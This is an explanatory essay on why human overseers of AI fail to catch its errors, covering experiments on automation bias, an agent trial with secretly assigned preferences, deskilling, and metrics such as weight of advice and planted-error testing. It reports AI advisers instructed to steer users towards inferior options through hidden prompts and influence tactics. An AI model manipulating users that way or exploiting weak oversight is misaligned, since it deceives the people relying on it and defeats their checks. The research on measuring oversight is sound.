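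The best reviewers have the most to lose from relying on a flawed tool. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six readers are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense. A tool that misses difficult cancers can do little harm to the accuracy of readers who would have missed them anyway.

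### An agent whose preferences were set by coin flip

In the cases so far, the AI's verdict was either right or wrong, but much expert work consists of choices where neither option is wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of who makes those choices. It starts from the usual assumption that when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks itself) writes the code and runs the numbers, the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

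In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data, to analyse a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service. The cooperative subsidised the service, and farms joined voluntarily. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and then had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%.

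*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that analysts had to make before the recommendation. They had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to adjust for differences between farms or compare how their results changed over time. They also had to decide whether to assess all member farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to count each farm equally or in proportion to its production. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case.

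For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions. Without the coin flips, analysts and agents might agree simply because they had learned the same methods, but shared training can't be the reason if an analyst's choices follow the coin flips.

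Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate:

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical questions | +72 | < .001 |
| Whether they recommended extending or ending the service | +17 | .069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate | +23 | .110 |
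| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | < .001 |

On the analytical questions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is the same result as the 72-point difference, because about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices, because what an analyst measures helps determine whether the estimated gain reaches the board's threshold. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the coin flips for the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

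According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed.

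Hardly any of this appeared in the analysts' own accounts. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

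People were bad at reporting such influence long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted this, but the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

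### Whether the analysts did anything wrong

There is a good case that they didn't. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and many analysts probably had no opinion beforehand. Someone with no preference between two sound methods loses little by taking a colleague's suggestion. The agent also improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. Median working time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

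However, the analysts mostly ended up with whichever option the agent argued for, so their being convinced was no evidence of which option suited the cooperative better. Scott Alexander was similarly convinced by books about ancient history, but he noticed the problem because he read several that contradicted one another. Each analyst heard only one agent make one case. It is harder to excuse the analysts who changed their minds than those who chose without a prior view. A good argument is a proper reason to abandon a position, but here a coin toss decided whether the agent would argue against the analyst's position, and when it did, analysts still changed their minds more often than not.

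This may be harmless for an analyst choosing between two sound methods, but it is a problem for the board, which sees a qualified person's name under the recommendation and assumes that someone other than the AI has thought about it. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. Correct code doesn't prevent this, and a reviewer who looks only for errors won't catch it, because neither option is an error. Turner wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. If the service passes the board's threshold when the analyst measures yield per hectare but fails when she measures yield per unit of cost, the board needs to know that more than it needs to know which measure she chose.

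So the analysts may have reasoned acceptably and still failed as a check on the agent. That failure matters if the board wanted a second opinion, because the analysts mostly repeated the agent's. If the board only wanted a competent analysis, it got a better one than most analysts produced alone.

The problem grows when many teams use the same model. Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without assigned preferences, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams work with agents that all favour the same option, and each team has an 86% chance of adopting it, eight or nine teams will choose it on average. An outsider would take that as strong evidence for the option, although the teams might have divided evenly without the agents. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that this kind of false consensus could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

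Several features of the trial may have made the influence look larger than it usually is. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent with the same preference might press it less or volunteer the alternative. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, so they had little knowledge of their own with which to challenge the agent's arguments, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. A 72-point effect is still unlikely to be an accident. An overseer who knows her subject well may resist more, but there is little evidence that she would. According to IT之家, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect.

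Because neither option was wrong, the trial also can't show how often analysts would have caught a mistake. A September 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues comes closer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated options for everyday financial and emotional problems before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a product that didn't exist or one that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by about five to eight. In the financial problems, 87% of people called the basic version of this adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of a version that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The participants were ordinary people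 making consumer choices, not overseers, but their ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

### Learning from cases that the AI has already labelled

Experience might correct excessive trust, because an overseer who works with an AI for long enough will see it fail. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

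The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when both answers should have been zero.

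Following the labels changed the evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. Of those treated, about 19 in the first group and 12 in the second would recover. Anyone who remembers the recoveries but forgets how many patients were treated will think the drug works better in the first group. The typical physician also saw only about three untreated patients in the first group, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug.

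The physicians may have been more reasonable than the results suggest. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. Vinas and colleagues concede that participants probably assumed somebody had validated the AI, and a physician who assumed this could sensibly keep some faith in its labels after 60 patients. The second experiment also had no group without labels, so the AI may not have caused the belief that a useless drug worked. People often credit a remedy when most patients recover anyway. The labels do explain the 20-point gap between the two groups of patients.

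A code reviewer can make the same mistake. Suppose that half of 1,000 changes are unsafe, and the AI flags 450 of the unsafe ones and 50 safe ones. She inspects all 500 flagged changes thoroughly, but only 50 of the other 500. She will find the 450 unsafe changes that the AI flagged and about 5 of the 50 that it missed. Based on these findings, she would estimate that the AI catches 99% of unsafe changes, but it actually catches 90%. If she relied even more on its flags to decide where to look, she would learn even less about what it misses.

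### Keeping the AI's bias after the AI has gone

Overseers can also learn an AI's errors and repeat them when they work alone. In earlier work by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by judging whether they contained more dark or light cells. The task was easy without help, but people assisted by a biased AI made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and they kept making the same kind of mistake after the help stopped.

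*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings prevent this. Participants classified 60 images with the biased AI and then 25 without it. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, stressing the errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from acquiring the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias people acquired.

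The third experiment added a group that worked without AI throughout. A warning takes little effort and is worth giving, but people who received it along with the AI's help still made more errors than this group. The task was also much simpler than code review, and the 25 unassisted images came soon after the assisted ones, so the experiments don't establish how long such a bias lasts. Vicente and Matute do cite a case study in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally adopted its criteria.

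If this happens to a reviewer, her errors become correlated with the AI's even on changes where she hasn't seen its verdict. In the earlier formula, ρ rises while a and b may stay the same.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can call a change safe, call it unsafe, or say that she can't tell. The third answer is valuable because it sends the change to someone better placed to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which AI advice nearly eliminated answers of this kind.

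Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

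In another experiment, AI advice made people less accurate but more confident. Without AI, they answered correctly 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered correctly 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76.

Financial incentives made people rely on AI somewhat less. In some conditions people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with access to AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Under the same terms, people without AI declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically,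 as it does in many search engines and code editors.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three leading models, which answered most of the questions correctly fairly often. Someone used to such models has reason to expect a good answer, so these results don't show that people were foolish to consult the AI. The experiments show what happens when that expectation is wrong and nothing on the screen shows it. In the software company, a reviewer who would have asked a security specialist about an unfamiliar storage library may instead read the AI's answer, "safe", and approve the change. The company then loses both the specialist's opinion and the sign that anyone was unsure.

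### Loss of skill

An overseer who rarely does the work herself may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period after the change was only three months.

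People may also never acquire the skill. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less, dividing the task into parts and examining what the agent produced. The study was small and didn't randomly assign how much each person delegated, so it can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions. But a company that rewards reviewers for the number of changes they clear will be rewarding heavier delegation, which was associated with invalid solutions in this study.

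Acquired bias can reduce the catch rate much more than loss of skill does. If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 75% to 65% and her errors stay independent of the AI's, her catch rate also falls to 65%, a moderate loss that the company can detect by testing her on old changes. If her accuracy stays at 75% but the correlation rises to 0.5, her catch rate falls to 10%, and an ordinary test of her accuracy won't reveal the drop.

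### Recording a first judgement

The obvious safeguard is for the reviewer to record her judgement before she sees the AI's verdict or explanation, and to keep that record separate from her final belief. In the running example, she records 40%, sees the verdict "unsafe", and moves to 86%. The company can use the 86% to decide what to do about the change, and the 40% to see that she and the AI initially disagreed. She can then revise her belief as far as the evidence warrants without erasing her disagreement. This also eases the difficulty with Christensen's principle, because a reviewer who has spotted a real error leaves her objection on record even if she then has to become less confident of it. Anyone who later combines her first judgement with the AI's verdict must still avoid counting shared evidence twice.

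Deciding first might also improve the final answer, by making her think before she has something to agree with. Early experiments supported this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think harder, including having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with just showing explanations, though people liked the most effective ones least. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), wrong AI advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before giving their own judgement.

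Later results are less encouraging. In the dermatology experiment, the order changed how many people deferred but not how accurate they were. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had taken a side before the agent opposed it usually gave way. They kept their side 40% of the time, whereas analysts overall chose against the agent only 14% of the time. Some of that difference must come from who took sides, since people with firm opinions are more likely to state them early.

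The record is useful even if it never changes her mind, because the AI's verdict on this change can't influence a judgement she has already written down. But if she has absorbed the AI's bias over hundreds of previous changes, or lost the habit of tracing a file name through the code, her first judgement will miss what the AI misses. A company that relies on first judgements therefore has reason to give its reviewers regular work without AI.

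The reviewer may also write "safe" after a glance if she knows that a more accurate verdict will follow in a few seconds. Her recorded judgements would then disagree with every flag, including every false alarm, and would never include a flaw that the AI had missed. The company would probably learn more by requiring a first judgement on a random fifth of changes, with enough time to read them properly, than by requiring a hurried one on all of them.

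People working with agents may have no clear chance to form a view before they see the AI's. If the AI wrote a code change, the comments and description already present the code as safe. In the Anthropic trial, the agent had usually stated its preference before the analyst had formed one. KIberblick suggests that people note which way they lean before they write their first instruction to the agent, and then ask it for the best argument against its own recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view first, or make the best case for each option. Either would be easy to build, but a company would still have to test whether analysts do more than adopt the option the agent argues for best.

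### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies on human overseers but does not require them to form their own judgement before seeing a system's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

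These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Vicente and Matute observe that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. Awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, and their experiments suggest that it helps but isn't enough. The power to override an output is also of little use to someone who has come to agree with it. A reviewer could understand the system, know about automation bias and have a working stop button, yet catch no errors because she copied every verdict.

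The article comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each misses a quarter of the false matches, and their errors are independent, both will miss about 6%. But the rule doesn't prevent them from seeing the system's proposed match and confidence score before they look at the faces. If that leads them to miss the same false matches, a quarter will still get through, as many as with one person checking.

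## Measuring whether overseers revise by the right amount

A company can easily count how often its reviewer ends up agreeing with the AI, but the count doesn't show whether she revises her beliefs too much or too little. Suppose she agrees with 90% of its verdicts. She may have reached nearly all of those conclusions on her own before seeing the AI's, so it hardly influenced her. Or she may have started with the opposite view on a third of them and then deferred to the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched to the AI's answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right when people followed it.

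Asking the reviewer how much she trusts the AI doesn't help much either. She may trust it because it usually agrees with her, or rely on it without trusting it because she has no time to do anything else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would only show that people know how often they follow the AI.

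### A record of 200 changes

To measure revision, the company needs to record four things about each change: the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's verdict and explanation, her final judgement, and whether the change was safe. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* why the first judgement matters. Without it, nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised good advice or already held the same view, or whether the AI's advice caused her mistake or she would have made it anyway.

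Suppose the company has this record for 200 changes, and the AI is right about 160 of them:

| AI's verdict | Reviewer's first judgement | Changes | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, both of which use only the changes where the reviewer and the AI first disagreed:

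relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice / own errors that met right advice = 32/40 = 0.8

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / right answers that met wrong advice = 15/30 = 0.5

Her accuracy rises from 75% (150 of 200) to 83.5% (167 of 200). The AI alone is right 80% of the time, so the collaboration is a success by the usual standard. But she catches fewer of the AI's 40 errors, with 30 (75%) caught in her first judgements and only 15 (37.5%) in her final ones.

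Whether she has revised by the right amount depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Using her first judgements, she would have accepted 10 wrong verdicts and rejected 40 right ones, while using her final judgements, she accepts 25 wrong verdicts and rejects 8 right ones. If accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the company would have done better to act on her first judgements.

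The same record shows how little an agreement rate reveals about accuracy. She ends up agreeing with the AI on 177 of the 200 changes, or 88.5%, after changing her answer to match the AI's in 47 of their 70 disagreements. If she had changed her answer in a different 47, her agreement rate would be the same, but her accuracy could be between 68.5% and 91.5%.

Relative AI reliance can also mislead when reported without relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. The group that saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

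A reviewer can use good judgement and still score low. The AI was right in 40 of the 70 disagreements, so a reviewer who can't tell which 40 should accept the AI's answer every time. Her relative self-reliance would be zero, even though she did the best she could with what she knew. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern, and they treat a perfect score on both measures as a theoretical goal.

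### Better discrimination or more willingness to agree

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from her readiness to give one answer rather than the other. Let H be the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the reviewer disagrees with, and F the share of its right verdicts that she disagrees with. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

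where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to disagree with the AI.

| | Disagrees with wrong verdicts | Disagrees with right verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Final judgement | 37.5% | 5% | 1.33 | 0.98 |

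Her sensitivity has hardly changed, so her accuracy has risen only because she agrees more often with a system that is usually right.

The theory also gives the best response bias for any set of costs:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of verdicts right × cost of rejecting a right one) / (share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one)]

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best value is ln(4)/1.33, or about 1.05. Hers is 0.98, so her accuracy is about as high as her sensitivity allows. If accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as bad, the best value is about −0.69. At that value she would catch about 91% of the AI's errors but also reject about half of its right verdicts. A company that wants this from her needs to tell her, because a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will object much less often.

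*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) seems to show a similar pattern. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

These formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong verdicts form two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also can't be used if she catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite. This easily happens when there are only a few errors.

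### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Researchers often define over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer from an AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition treats a close call the same as a case where the person had strong reason to reject the answer. They instead compare people with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

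They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she sides with the AI, which for the reviewer is 47/70, or 67%. They then divide what she loses, compared with the ideal, into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

B is the overseer's accuracy, and R is the ideal decision-maker's. Rᵐ is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has to side with the AI as often as the overseer does but can choose when. R₀ is the accuracy of always following the AI or always following the overseer's first judgement, whichever is better. Guo and colleagues allow any measure of payoff in place of accuracy, so a company can include the extra cost of a missed error.

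If the ideal decision-maker could tell who was right in every disagreement, R would be 95% and Rᵐ would be 91.5%, with R₀ at 80% and B at 83.5%. The overseer's reliance loss is then 3.5/15, or 23%, and her discrimination loss is 8/15, or 53%. She accepts the AI's changes a little too often, but she loses more than twice as much by accepting the wrong ones, and telling her to trust the AI less would not fix that larger loss.

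Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with LSAT questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did side with the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from seeing people's own answers. The AI was so much better than they were that no explanation could have made the pair much more accurate than the AI alone.

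Working out what the ideal decision-maker could have known is difficult. If every case is different, calculating the ideal from the results amounts to looking up the right answer to each case. No reviewer could do that, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases.

The choice of standard can reverse the assessment. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a change affects file storage. The AI is right in 13 of the 35 disagreements about storage and in 27 of the other 35. The best policy is then to trust the reviewer on storage and the AI elsewhere, which gives an accuracy of 84.5%. With her accuracy of 83.5%, the reviewer achieves more than three quarters of the improvement over the AI alone that this policy would give, but less than a quarter of the improvement that perfect knowledge would give.

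Guo and colleagues also assume that explanations tell the ideal decision-maker nothing new, because the AI derives them from the case and its own answer. If so, an explanation can only help a real person use information she already has. This assumption is reasonable when the person and the AI see the same short text, but less so when the AI has read forty files and the reviewer has opened three, because the explanation may point her to evidence she would never have found.

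### Numerical estimates and the pathology study

Some overseers have to estimate a quantity. The usual measure of how far they move is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the reviewer first estimates that a flaw exposes 400 customers' files, the AI estimates 900, and she settles on 750, she has moved 350 of the 500 files between the two estimates. The weight is therefore 350/500, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

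*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) used measures of this kind, and a count of harmful switches, to study 28 trained pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates in front of them. A ten-second countdown applied to half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires.

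In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

The rate sounds low partly because the 560 include every estimate where the AI was right, or where the expert was already wrong, and so had no right answer for the AI to overturn. The software reviewer's record shows how much the choice of denominator matters. She abandoned 15 right answers because of wrong advice, which is

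- 7.5% of all 200 changes, the pathology study's method
- 21% of the 70 disagreements, one of the definitions of over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list
- 50% of the 30 changes on which wrong advice could have misled her

If the company also counts the 10 errors that she and the AI both made, she accepted 62.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts. The last two figures are the useful ones for oversight, because the first two shrink as the AI improves, even if she resists its errors no better than before.

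The pathologists' results also depended on what counted as an improvement. With the AI, their average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0, but more of their switches across the 25% line were harmful than helpful. For example, if the truth is 26%, an expert who moves from 30% to 24% halves her error but ends up on the wrong side of the line. Time pressure didn't change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was about 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

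In a statistical model of all the estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final ones, and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of the experts' apparent skill at telling good AI estimates from bad may be an illusion, because experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers even without an AI. If an expert's first estimate was unusually far out, her second would probably be closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI estimate. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

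Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark of 0.5 as the rational weight for advice that is well intentioned and independent, and note that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. But 0.5 is right only if the two judges are equally accurate. For independent errors that don't lean in either direction,

best weight = (own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the AI's typical error is half the expert's and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the AI's figure is 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1, and the expert should adopt the AI's figure. To tell whether a weight of 0.44 is too high or too low, we therefore need to know how accurate both judges are and how correlated their errors are.

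The measure is also undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it can become very large when the two are close. Researchers often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which hides cases where people move away from the advice or overshoot it. A common alternative divides the size of the person's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the advice. This always gives a figure from 0 to 1, but doesn't show the direction of the move. If the reviewer starts at 400 and the AI's estimate is 600, she scores one third whether she moves a third of the way towards it or moves away to 200.

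### Credences

When the reviewer states a probability, the company can average her Brier scores over many judgements:

Brier score = average of (credence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for an unsafe change and 0 for a safe one, and lower is better. In the opening example, where the AI is right 90% of the time, her score depends on how far she revises her first credence of 40%:

| What she does after the verdict | Credence after "unsafe" | Credence after "safe" | Brier score |
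|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her first credence | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Moves half as far as she should | 63% | 23% | 0.127 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 86% | 7% | 0.089 |
| Adopts the verdict with certainty | 100% | 0% | 0.100 |

The score is best when a reviewer revises by exactly the right amount, and it gets worse if she revises too much or too little. However, it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, and when dangers are rare, a reviewer can score very well without reading any code. If 1 change in 100 is unsafe, a reviewer who says "1%" every time scores 0.0099.

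Calibration error is narrower. The company sorts her judgements into groups by how confident she was, and then calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose an overseer is 90% confident in 100 of the AI's verdicts, of which 75 are right, and 60% confident in another 100, of which 55 are right. Her calibration error is ½ × 15 + ½ × 5, or 10 points. The formula doesn't show whether she was overconfident or underconfident. It also needs plenty of data, because with only ten judgements in a group, a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% confident will appear off by about 10 points on average.

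Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own:

calibration gap = people's calibration error − model's calibration error

discrimination gap = model's AUC − people's AUC

In one study, people saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. People's AUC was between 59% and 60% for all three models, while the models' own was between 75% and 78%. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the explanation's wording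 ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's confidence, people's AUC and calibration both moved closer to the models'.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, but the method applies to any model that can output a confidence level. Its main weakness for oversight is that it uses the model's confidence as the standard. A reviewer could close both gaps by copying that confidence exactly, but she would then be unable to catch errors the AI made with high confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also didn't record what people thought before they saw the model's answer, so the gaps measure how well people judged the model but not how much the answer changed their minds.

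None of these measures separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict. The company could separate them by asking for the reviewer's credence after the verdict and again after the explanation. Dividing her second odds by her first gives the likelihood ratio she implicitly assigns to the explanation. Suppose convincing explanations typically raise her credence from 86% to 97%. Her odds have then risen from 6:1 to about 32:1, a ratio of 5.4. If the right ratio is 4/3, as in the earlier example of a convincing explanation, she should have stopped at 89%.

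### Rare errors and planted errors

All these calculations need examples of the AI being wrong, and an accurate AI makes few errors. Even in the 200-change record, which contains 40 errors, a final catch rate of 37.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 53%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 200 changes will contain two errors on average, with a 13% chance of containing none.

Showing that a reviewer is very reliable takes longer still. To conclude with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5% of the AI's errors, the company would have to see her catch 59 in a row. If the AI errs on 1% of changes, she would have to review about 5,900 changes, which would take more than a year at 20 a day. Someone would also have to establish the truth about every change. Investigating only the changes on which she and the AI disagree would save work, but in the 200-change record it would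 miss the 10 errors they both made.

Planted errors can shorten the process. The company takes changes it already knows are unsafe, attaches the verdict "safe" with a supporting explanation, and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work, with a safeguard to stop anyone from releasing them. If 2% of the changes she reviews contain planted errors, she will see 59 of them in about 3,000 changes, and nobody has to investigate the right answers.

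Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. A crude flaw with a careless explanation would make the reviewer look better than she is. The company could instead plant the AI's own past mistakes, with their original explanations, or run the AI repeatedly on old unsafe changes and use the cases where it wrongly called them safe. But it can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already discovered. If the reviewer and the AI share a blind spot, the rest of the company may share it too, and a high catch rate on planted errors would be falsely reassuring.

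The proportion of planted errors also matters. Schemmer and colleagues had people identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected the reviews so that the AI was right about only half of the ones shown, which gave them many more errors to study. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%. People who expect half the advice to be wrong may be more suspicious than people who see one error a month, so the 69% may not carry over to ordinary work.

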